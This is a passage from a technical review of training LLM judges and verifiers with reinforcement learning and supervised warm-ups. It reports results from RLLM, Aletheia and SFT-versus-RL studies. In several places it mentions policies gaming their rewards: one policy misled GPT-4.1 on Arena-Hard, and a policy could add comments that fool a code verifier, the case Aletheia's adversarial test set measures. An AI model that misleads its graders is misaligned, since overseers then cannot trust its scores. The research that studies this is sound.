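A judge's accuracy still matters when the differences between judges are large. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and equations. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, which agreed with human labels on 95.2 percent of a difficult test set, the policy's average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With a small fine-tuned verifier that agreed on 82.7 percent, the score fell to 9.5. But the same small verifier raised the math average of another policy, Qwen3-1.7B, from 35.2 to 37.7 on different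 training problems, so whether a verifier helps at all can depend on the policy and the data.

### RLLM: gains from a judge trained by RL alone

The same paper from Meta describes RLLM, which trains a judge by RL and then uses it to train a policy. The judge starts from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and is trained with J1's method, with no warm-up on judgments. Aggarwal and colleagues had the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 answers to each problem, and gpt-oss-120b labeled them right or wrong, which produced a balanced set of 18,774 examples. Liu's experiment also used labels from gpt-oss-120b, but the RLLM judge isn't given that model's reasoning.

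The policy then trained on 3,000 math problems whose answers a simple rule can't check. The judge decided whether each solution was correct without a reference answer. The table gives the policy's accuracy in percent after training with different judges. The math column is an average over five competitions.

| Source of rewards | Math | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
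| Best conventional reward model on math | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained as a judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct RL | 43.4 | 18.8 |

These gains are more trustworthy than high scores from a gold judge because the competition problems have known numerical answers, so a policy can't improve its result on them by misleading a judge. OpenAI's o3 graded the physics answers, which are harder to check by rule. In 168 cases where o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed about a math answer, o3 matched the human label 94 percent of the time.

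Most of the improvement in math came from using a capable reasoning model as the judge. The untrained Qwen3-32B accounts for 6.7 of the 8.2 points, and direct RL on judging adds the other 1.5. That 1.5 depends heavily on one competition, HMMT 2024, where the policy scored 26.7 with the untrained judge and 33.3 with the RL-trained one. Across the other four competitions, the RL-trained judge's average advantage is only 0.3 points. When both judges have reference answers, the advantage is 2.1 points over all five competitions and 0.9 without HMMT 2024.

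In *RLLM*, a separate paper on the method, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues report the judges' accuracy on held-out answers. Direct RL raised it from 70.3 to 81.1 percent, a far larger gain than the policy's. Adding reference answers raised the trained judge's accuracy to 92.4 percent, but the policy trained with that judge scored 43.2 in math, no better than with the judge that had no reference answers. One reason they suggest is that a policy learns nothing from even an accurate judge when its answers to a problem are all right or all wrong. They recommend testing judges by training policies on them as well as by measuring accuracy.

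Direct RL also failed to improve the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy at judging its own answers went from 56.6 to 56.9 percent, and the policy trained with it as the judge scored 37.8 in math, a point below the policy trained with the same judge before RL.

RLLM's chat experiments used only untrained judges, so they don't show how well RL-trained judges would work. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers during training, its win rate on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, rose from 39.2 to 49.2 percent, and its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 6.9 to 14.7. GPT-4o graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain warrants particular caution because Liu's Llama policy had misled GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark.

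RLLM therefore shows that a judge trained without a warm-up can provide useful rewards, at least for math. Aggarwal and colleagues did not train a distilled judge for comparison, so their results don't show whether a warm-up would have helped. Their judge also had an easier task than Liu's RL-only judges. It was almost 20 times the size of the policy and judged whether solutions were correct, while Liu's judges were no larger than 8B and rated the general quality of answers from policies of similar size.

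It may also matter which model wrote the judge's training answers. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 32B judge on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B instead of the policy's own, the policy scored 41.1 and 40.4 in math, below the 41.9 it reached with the untrained judge. Liu's judges also learned from other models' answers. Retraining the RL-only judges on the policies' answers, including those written later in the policies' training, would test whether the judges failed because they lacked the teacher's reasoning or because they lacked relevant examples.

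## When supervised training helps or limits later reinforcement learning: evidence from problem-solving models

Few experiments on judges vary the amount of SFT or start from a true base model. Researchers have studied both more carefully in problem-solving models, mostly in mathematics. Their results may not carry over to judging, a different task in which models are far more likely to guess correctly by chance.

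Much of this work tests the claim in the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. On this view, SFT teaches a model to reproduce its examples, while RL teaches skills that also work on unfamiliar tasks. RM-R1 uses the same argument to justify RL after its warm-up. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes the evidence for this view as showing that SFT is useful for establishing output conventions, while RL generalizes more strongly in controlled tasks.

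### Higher scores after SFT, lower scores after RL

Developers often pick the model that scores best after SFT and start RL from it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works by training hundreds of models from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, first on worked math solutions and then with GRPO.

Repeating the same examples often made the SFT score a misleading guide to performance after RL. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower after SFT than one trained on fewer, repeated examples, but about 6 points higher after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs (full passes through the data), but its score after RL stopped improving after two. But in most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them,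 both before and after RL.

Simple examples had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random sample, but scored clearly lower after RL. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn and probably teach it less about hard problems.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Base are the most relevant to direct RL, because SCI-Verifier's smaller judge started from the same model. SFT raised the model's math scores a lot, but its scores after RL were mostly about the same as or lower than those from direct RL. Only SFT on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, clearly improved the final result. Qwen3's pretraining may already have included many worked solutions, leaving less for SFT to add.

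Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times per recipe and reported only the best result, so readers can't tell how often a recipe failed. They also capped sequences at about 8,000 tokens. Models that scored higher after SFT still tended to score higher after RL, so SFT scores are of some use.

### Better predictors of the final result

One better predictor is the SFT loss on held-out examples. With heavy repetition, this loss can rise even while the model's benchmark accuracy keeps improving, probably because the model becomes too confident in memorized wording and gives little probability to other sound solutions. Its samples then vary less, so GRPO has fewer distinct solutions to learn from.

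The other predictor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. At $k=64$, the first model still scores 50 percent and the second scores almost 100. GRPO can learn nothing from the first model's groups, which are all right or all wrong, but it can learn from nearly all of the second model's.

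The table gives the rank correlation between each measure after SFT and accuracy after RL, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
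| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Each correlation is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, and all the correlations are for math. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the SFT variant with the best score before RL had the worst score after it. But pass@k at large $k$ did not always rank the variants correctly there either.

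### How much SFT is enough

RL can also nearly erase large differences between SFT models. In *PRIOR* (2026), which trained models to use tools on questions about images, three SFT versions scored 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 percent. After RL they scored 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent.

A weak SFT model may therefore be a good starting point, but some SFT can still be essential. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.0 percent accuracy. SFT on just eight examples before GRPO raised this to 69.3 percent, even though the examples' reasoning was corrupted and could teach only the form of a solution. A similar test would show whether SCI-Verifier's base model needed a warm-up mainly to learn the output format.

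Models sometimes need to learn more than the form from SFT before RL works well. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints of one SFT run, on problems that required combining skills. RL generalized poorly from the checkpoint at 1,000 steps, much better from 2,000, and best from about 3,000. Accuracy before RL had improved only moderately between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The extra SFT probably taught skills that RL could combine but not easily discover. The 4,000-step checkpoint still responded well to RL, so fitting the SFT data closely did not do the harm that repetition did in Kang's experiments.

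### Direct RL at different stages of pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining direct RL requires. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained one model with RL, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by RL. All three used the same math questions. The RL reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, with a small bonus for format.

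On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, direct RL raised accuracy from about 2 to 18 percent when applied after just 4 billion tokens of pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, a model this size should get about 20 billion. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL.

The earliest successes were unreliable, however. According to the team's blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the results for early checkpoints come from the best of four runs that differed only in random seed. At 4 billion tokens, a failed run had nearly the same training reward as a successful one, but its reward on new questions stayed around 10 percent, all from the format bonus. RL seems to have memorized the training answers, as SFT does according to the slogan. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

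Whether direct RL matches the two-stage recipe also depends on the SFT data. In their main comparison, Bansal and colleagues used one worked solution per question for SFT. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT followed by RL had the best accuracy on single attempts. Developers who can cheaply sample many traces from a strong teacher are closer to the second case.

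SFT followed by RL also outperformed direct RL on MATH, a set of harder problems from competitions. Direct RL improved each checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never caught up. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy before and after RL, but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining did increase the gain, and direct RL then matched SFT alone.

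Sampling more answers per question was not a substitute for this preparation. On questions that the model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, using 5 rollouts led to similar final accuracy to using 64, with much less computation.

After SFT, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Direct RL raised both. SFT also lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left those scores almost unchanged.

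A fifth of these checkpoints' pretraining data was mathematics, and the mixture included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. A model pretrained on ordinary web text might therefore need far more than 10 billion tokens before direct RL works as well.

### RL against SFT on the model's own correct answers

RL differs from ordinary SFT in both its objective and its data. To separate the two, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers, a form of rejection sampling. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same training problems, and checked answers with the same program. Each problem gives a range of integers and a series of operations, such as keeping the even numbers and taking the median, and the answer is a single integer.

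The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For the first two sets, both methods could use 19,200 sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine settings for SFT on each training set and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain GRPO's advantage. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3 percent.

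| Training problems | SFT on correct samples | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Mixed, filtered | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Before training, Chaudhry predicted that filtering the problems would let SFT recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, SFT scored 2.7 points lower with the filtered set than with the full mixed one, though a difference that small could be noise. Three rounds of SFT, with new answers sampled from the improved model, helped more, recovering 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point advantage. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its more frequent resampling (300 times instead of 3), its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples on this set.

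The SFT data was also unbalanced. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples came from hard problems, which accounted for most of GRPO's gain. Limiting the number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap. The study covers one artificial task and one base model, and it trained only a small set of added weights.

In a control run, Chaudhry rewarded any complete, explicit answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5 to 60.3 percent, but accuracy when the model always wrote its most probable next token fell from 67.3 to 63.7 percent. An early gain in RL may therefore come more from better formatting than from better reasoning.

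### SFT on answers from a model that RL has trained

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim more directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and measured its average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and commonsense reasoning. RL raised this score from 33.8 to 43.8.

They then tried to match the RL result with SFT. The training examples came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the 7B model already trained with RL. The smaller datasets had one correct answer per problem. The larger ones had about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had sampled, and 98,000 of these were wrong.

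| Source of SFT examples | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained 7B model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT on the larger dataset from the RL-trained model scored within 0.1 points of RL. Hou and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen mixture generalizes better than RL, but its 0.6-point lead is about one standard error, and they trained each model only once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. SFT and RL are best treated as equal here.

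The extra answers helped because they differed from one another. Repeating a smaller set for the same amount of computation gave worse results outside mathematics. But Kang's models, which were tested on mathematics, did better with two epochs on half the examples than with one epoch on all of them, so the value of extra examples may depend on the test tasks. The larger datasets also contained more of the less common solution methods, and the models trained on them used those methods more often on new tasks.

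The result still depended on RL to train the model that wrote the best examples, so it does not show that SFT can replace RL. SFT on a similar number of answers from Qwen3-14B fell 7.1 points short. Chaudhry's SFT examples came from the base model, and a large gap remained even with equal numbers of samples. Together, the two studies suggest that much of RL's advantage comes from improving the model that writes the training answers. Once those better answers exist, SFT can copy most of the benefit.

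Output format may also explain part of the difference in generalization, and some of what looks like memorization by SFT may be a failure to answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10 percent. The model trained on the small Qwen3-14B dataset scored 1.1 percent, probably because the scoring program often failed to find its answer. The model did equally badly on a variant of the test. Without those two benchmarks, RL's lead over that model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

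### Predictions for judges

These studies suggest choosing a warm-up by the judge's accuracy after RL rather than straight after SFT. The result in *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* is consistent with this advice. After warm-up, its judge scored far below a label-trained version, so a developer comparing SFT scores would have chosen the label-trained one, but the judge overtook that version after RL. However, the study did not run RL from the label-trained model, and the advice remains untested on judges. Testing it would require full RL runs from several warm-up checkpoints, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

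Pass@64 is unlikely to help with that choice when a judge has only two possible verdicts. Even a judge that is right 10 percent of the time has a 99.9 percent chance of giving at least one right verdict in 64 attempts. The measure might work for tasks with many possible answers, such as finding the first wrong step in a solution. Held-out loss on example judgments could work for either kind of task if the warm-ups being compared draw on the same data. No one has tested either measure as a way to choose a judge's warm-up.

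A base model may also need very few example judgments. Direct RL from Qwen3-4B-Base worked on Chaudhry's integer problems, so SCI-Verifier's failure with the same model does not mean that the model is unsuited to RL. The judging format or the rewards for lucky guesses more likely caused the failure. Eight examples might fix the format, but they would not make guesses succeed less often. *CE-RM* (2026) used about 2,200 example judgments to warm up a pointwise judge, and nobody has tested whether a handful would be enough for a base model.

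Kang's results also cast doubt on warm-ups with short, easy traces, such as SCI-Verifier's. In the closest test on judges, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, judges trained on longer traces agreed better with the gold judge after RL. Those traces also differed in the teacher's effort, so the effect of length alone is still unknown.

SFT on a judge's own correct verdicts should work less well than SFT on a solver's own correct answers. In the earlier worked example of a verifier with no warm-up, keeping only the correct verdicts raised the share of sound traces from 10 to just 17 percent. Even if the model reproduced that filtered mixture exactly, sound traces would become the majority only after four rounds of sampling and SFT. JudgeLRM's comparison of SFT with RL doesn't test this, because its SFT judges learned from GPT-4's scores instead of their own filtered judgments.

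A long warm-up could make a judge lose some of the general knowledge it needs to check answers, as SFT on math did to Bansal's models. RM-R1 compared RL with and without a warm-up only on RewardBench, so its results can't show whether this happens. A better test would compare judges trained both ways on subjects missing from the warm-up examples.

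## Aletheia: whether a warmed-up code verifier still needs online reinforcement learning

Direct RL has worked for judges that start from reasoning models, but it takes a lot of compute because the judge has to write new judgments throughout training. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested how much of this compute developers can save. They trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to judge computer programs, mostly starting from DeepSeek-tuned Qwen models. The verifiers' warm-up was in general reasoning, not judging, so the full method is direct RL from a reasoning model, and each method that uses less compute leaves out part of it.

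A code verifier predicts whether a program works without running it. Running the program is more reliable, but it requires good tests and a suitable software environment, which many coding tasks lack.

### The programs and their labels

The verifier reads a programming problem with two to five candidate programs and picks the one that is fully correct. The problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with about 25 test cases each. Eight open models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran each solution to measure the share of tests it passed. Each set of candidates comes from a single model, and exactly one candidate passes every test.

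Unlike JudgeLRM's labels and most of SCI-Verifier's, these labels don't depend on another model's judgments. They can still be wrong if the tests miss a bug. The researchers kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90 percent of known correct submissions and rejected more than 90 percent of known wrong ones, so a few faulty programs are probably labeled correct.

The training set has 50,000 lists, but they cover only 1,247 problems, or about 40 lists per problem. The weaker model of each family wrote the programs, and the wrong ones pass at most half of the tests. Four test sets use different problems:

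- The held-out set has 3,000 lists of the same kind as the training lists.
- The strong set has 3,000 lists of programs by larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B instead of the 8B version.
- The hard set has 3,000 lists in which the wrong programs pass 70 to 90 percent of the tests.
- The adversarial set has 18,000 lists, made by adding six kinds of misleading text to the held-out lists. A wrong program might claim to be the competition's reference solution, or a comment in the correct program might say that it contains an error.

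Choosing from a list also makes lucky guesses less common than with a yes-or-no verdict. A random choice is right 32 percent of the time on average, and 20 percent of the time with five candidates. If sound reasoning is right 90 percent of the time, its average advantage over guessing is 0.7 with five candidates and 0.4 with a yes-or-no verdict. In the earlier example of a verifier that reasons soundly in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, using five candidates would raise the share of sound traces among the rewarded ones from 17 to 33 percent. Right verdicts would still be common enough for GRPO, since a group of 16 guesses would all be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

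A small experiment supports training on lists. A 7B verifier trained on lists picked the correct program from a pair 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for one trained on pairs. Both received the same number of updates, but the lists contained more programs, which may also have helped.

### Leaving out one part of the recipe

The full recipe, GRPO-Think, samples 16 judgments per list from the current model. A right choice earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a judgment in the wrong format −1. Judgments can run to 16,384 tokens. Three other recipes each remove one component:

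- GRPO-Instruct removes the long written reasoning. It starts from Qwen2.5 instruct models, which write a short analysis before the verdict.
- RAFT removes learning from wrong outputs. It samples from the current model, keeps up to five right judgments per list, and trains on them with the SFT loss. INSAIT's *RAFT 7B*, the model card for one of the released verifiers, calls this "on-policy rejection sampling fine-tuning".
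- DPO-Think removes sampling from the current model. It learns from pairs of right and wrong judgments that the researchers collected before training.

Another variant, batch-online GRPO, makes four updates on each batch of samples instead of one, so some samples come from a slightly older version of the model. All the recipes ran for 781 updates, about one pass over the data. The table gives average percent accuracy on the four test sets, with the cost per update in brackets. DPO's cost includes collecting the judgments.

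| Recipe | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Think | 44.4 ($7.81) | 65.1 ($15.10) | 80.5 ($36.99) |
| GRPO-Instruct | 35.4 ($0.59) | 50.1 ($2.07) | 54.3 ($9.46) |
| RAFT | 32.3 ($4.17) | 52.7 ($6.95) | 67.2 ($12.91) |
| DPO-Think | 21.1 ($5.95) | 55.9 ($6.40) | 73.9 ($7.09) |
| Batch-online GRPO | 39.0 ($4.32) | 55.5 ($9.59) | 75.3 ($31.14) |

GRPO-Think has the highest average at every size, but its most valuable component depends on model size. Training without samples from the current model lowers the score by 23 points at 1.5B, 9 at 7B and 7 at 14B. Removing long reasoning lowers it by 9 points at 1.5B, 15 at 7B and 26 at 14B. Removing wrong outputs lowers it by 12 to 13 points at every size.

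### Why small verifiers needed online sampling

Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model matters most for small verifiers. J1 showed a similar pattern, with a larger lead over the DPO-trained EvalPlanner at 8B than at 70B. In Aletheia, however, much of the effect at 1.5B comes from missing verdicts. The small DPO verifier often wrote without stopping and gave a readable answer only 43 percent of the time. It scored below random choice because unreadable answers count as wrong.

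Dividing accuracy by the share of readable verdicts gives a rough idea of how well each verifier judged when it did finish:

| Size | Recipe | Accuracy | Readable verdicts | Accuracy when readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO-Think | 44.4 | 99.3 | 44.7 |
| 1.5B | RAFT | 32.3 | 73.4 | 44.0 |
| 1.5B | DPO-Think | 21.1 | 43.2 | 48.8 |
| 7B | GRPO-Think | 65.1 | 93.2 | 69.8 |
| 7B | RAFT | 52.7 | 84.7 | 62.2 |
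| 7B | DPO-Think | 55.9 | 94.2 | 59.3 |
| 14B | GRPO-Think | 80.5 | 96.0 | 83.9 |
| 14B | RAFT | 67.2 | 97.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | DPO-Think | 73.9 | 99.5 | 74.3 |

On this measure, the 1.5B DPO verifier is slightly ahead of GRPO-Think, while GRPO-Think leads by about 10 points at both 7B and 14B. The 1.5B DPO verifier may have finished mainly on easier lists, which would inflate its score. Even so, the figures suggest that online sampling helped the 1.5B model mostly by teaching it to finish, and that the benefit to judging did not shrink between 7B and 14B. GRPO can correct endless judgments because it samples and penalizes them, whereas DPO does not use what the verifier writes during training.

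Sampling several judgments and taking the most common verdict also helped. With eight samples per list, the 1.5B DPO verifier almost matched batch-online GRPO, largely because at least one sample was more likely to be readable. A short round of online training after DPO might fix the problem with less compute, but the researchers did not test this.

The source of DPO's training judgments may matter too. DeepSeek-tuned models from 1.5B to 14B generated them, so a small verifier learned partly from larger models. Larger models are right more often, so they probably generated most of the preferred judgments. Those judgments would then resemble the 14B verifier's own outputs more than the 1.5B verifier's. Training each verifier only on judgments from its own starting model would separate the effect of size from this mismatch.

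Batch-online GRPO was a poor compromise at 14B because it used more than four times as much compute as DPO for a gain of 1.4 points. Out-of-date samples may not explain all of its 5-point deficit, since it also limited updates differently from GRPO-Think.

### Long reasoning and large verifiers

Comparing GRPO-Instruct with GRPO-Think doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they start from different models. As in RM-R1, the instruct and reasoning models differ in their earlier training. GRPO-Instruct was also limited to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of GRPO-Think's limit.

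Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained GRPO-Think with shorter limits as well, which allows a fairer test of length:

| Starting model | Token limit in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 4,096 | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Reasoning | 4,096 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning | 8,192 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning | 16,384 | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

With the same 4,096-token limit, the reasoning model leads the instruct model by 1 to 2 points at 1.5B and 7B and by 8 at 14B. Raising the reasoning model's limit to 16,384 tokens adds 7 points at 1.5B, 14 at 7B and 18 at 14B. The larger verifiers therefore gain more from long reasoning, and about two-thirds of the 26-point gap at 14B comes from the higher token limit. Part of the remaining 8 points could come from the starting model's earlier training.

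Using a reasoning model did not by itself make the verifier more robust. At 7B with the shortest limit, the reasoning verifier scored 44.0 percent on the adversarial set, while the instruct model scored 52.2 percent. With the longest limit, the 7B reasoning verifier reached 65.0 percent. The test may be unfair to the reasoning models, because the researchers chose the six kinds of misleading text that most often fooled the DeepSeek-tuned family.

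The same comparison with Olmo3-7B, another open model that comes in reasoning and instruct versions, gave a similar result. GRPO-Think averaged 76.1 percent and GRPO-Instruct 57.3.

### Learning from wrong judgments

RAFT is similar to the SFT on correct samples that Chaudhry compared with GRPO, but it draws new samples after every update. It still scores 12 to 13 points below GRPO-Think, so frequent resampling alone isn't enough to match GRPO-Think for these verifiers.

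Wrong judgments are probably a large part of the explanation. At larger model sizes, RAFT's training became unstable, and its reward sometimes fell as training went on. But RAFT also differed from GRPO in other settings, with twice the learning rate and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

RAFT's score also depends heavily on how many right judgments it keeps. Training the 14B verifier on all of them gave 51.2 percent, while keeping at most five per list gave 67.2 percent. Without a cap, easy lists contribute many more examples than hard ones, so they dominate the training. With Olmo3-7B, RAFT averaged 70.7 percent, only 5.4 points below GRPO-Think and slightly above DPO. The value of wrong judgments may therefore vary more between model families than it did between sizes of the same family.

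### DPO at a fifth of the cost

At 14B, DPO cost $7.09 per update and GRPO-Think cost $36.99, about 5.2 times as much. Over 781 updates, that comes to about $5,500 and $28,900. The 14B DPO verifier also beat the 7B GRPO-Think verifier by 9 points at less than half the training cost, though the larger model costs more to run after training.

DPO's cost hardly changes with the size of the verifier, which suggests that most of it comes from collecting the judgments. A developer who trains several verifiers on the same judgments would need to collect them only once.

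The paper describes the 14B DPO verifier as comparable to the full recipe. Whether this is true depends on the test:

| 14B recipe | Held-out | Strong | Hard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Think | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 83.7 |
| DPO-Think | 82.6 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| RAFT | 75.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| GRPO-Instruct | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

GRPO-Think is clearly better than DPO when the programs come from stronger writers or contain misleading text. On the adversarial set, it makes 16 errors per 100 lists, compared with 29 for DPO. This difference matters most if the verifier supplies rewards in RL, because a policy can learn to add comments that mislead the verifier.

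DPO matches GRPO-Think only on the hard set, and unfinished judgments affect that result as well. GRPO-Think gave a readable verdict on 90.4 percent of the hard lists and DPO on 99.0 percent. When they gave one, GRPO-Think was correct about 74 percent of the time and DPO about 68 percent. The paper's conclusion that online sampling does little for hard comparisons may reflect the token limit. The reported margin of error of 0.7 points is also too small. It would be about 1.7 points even if the 3,000 hard lists were independent, and they come from only 137 problems.

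The case for DPO is stronger in a separate test where the verifiers picked the best of several programs. GRPO-Think scored 24.8 and DPO 23.8, each plus or minus about 2.6 points, while GRPO-Instruct scored 18.6.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested how well each verifier could rank a whole list, which they treat as a sign of its usefulness as a source of rewards. The verifier compares every pair of programs, and the number of wins gives the ranking. The measure is a form of Kendall's tau:

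$$\tau = \frac{n_C - n_D}{\sqrt{(n_C + n_D + T)(n_C + n_D)}}$$

Here $n_C$ is the number of pairs that the verifier ranks in the same order as their test results, $n_D$ is the number it ranks in the opposite order, and $T$ is the number with equal wins. If the verifier ranks five of the six pairs among four programs correctly and reverses one, tau is 0.67. At 14B, the average tau, multiplied by 100, was 52.0 for GRPO-Think and 41.5 for DPO, a wider gap than in accuracy.

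Ranking requires the verifiers to compare two wrong programs, which they never did in training. Like agreement with a gold judge, ranking accuracy is only a proxy for usefulness in RL. Training policies on the DPO and GRPO-Think verifiers would show whether the one that needs less compute is good enough for RL.

### The missing warm-up comparison

Aletheia's results provide little evidence on whether the reasoning models' earlier training was necessary. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train a verifier from the pretrained model behind each reasoning model, so there is no score for the same RL without the reasoning traces. The instruct models can't serve as that comparison because they also had extensive post-training.

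The experiments also don't combine SFT on judgments with GRPO. SFT alone, on the correct judgments from the DPO dataset, scored 18.7 percent at 1.5B, 39.9 percent at 7B and 58.6 percent at 14B. DPO scored 15 points higher at 14B by also using the incorrect judgments. SFT is therefore a poor substitute for RL here, but as with the Xiaohongshu search model, a low score doesn't rule it out as a warm-up.

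## Which example judgments to use for the warm-up

Most developers choose warm-up examples by rejection sampling, keeping only judgments with the right verdict, as Aletheia did for its SFT verifiers. Often several judgments of the same item pass this filter, so developers need another rule to choose among them. The published rules differ, most obviously on whether to prefer long or short traces.

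### Right verdicts with bad reasons

A judgment whose verdict matches the label can still be badly reasoned. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The first answer was better, but the actual reason was that the second contained historical errors. A model that imitates this judgment learns to skip fact-checking.

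To measure how common this is, they compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The critique behind a right verdict was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for RM-R1's 7B reasoning model. On math problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Claude wrote most of RM-R1's roughly 8,700 example judgments, so a third of the ones with right verdicts may have had poor reasons. The true rates could be lower, because a sound critique can raise a different point from the human one.

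Later RL may not repair such habits. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3 judge with a reward for the verdict alone, and the share of human experts' reasons that the judge gave fell from 25 to 21 percent. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent of the total. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' reasons, the judge gave 37 percent of them. With that reward, a 14B judge averaged 82.9 percent on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 76.8 with the verdict-only reward. Comparing a judgment's reasons with those of experts could also filter warm-up examples, but few preference datasets include written reasons.

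The outlook is better when the verdict depends on finding an error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final verdict can also improve how well a model checks individual steps, if the validity of those steps determines the outcome.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter filter. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, labels every step of a math solution as correct or incorrect. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview write example verifications, then filtered these traces in two ways. Keeping only traces whose verdict on every step matched human labels left 65,000, while checking only the final verdict left 128,000. A 1.5B model trained on the smaller set was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions to math problems than one trained on the larger set, although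 the paper shows this comparison only in a plot. The result partly reflects the task, because step labels are part of this verifier's answer, so a trace that gets them wrong teaches wrong answers as well as bad reasoning. The benefit might be smaller for a judge that gives only one verdict.

### The longest correct trace

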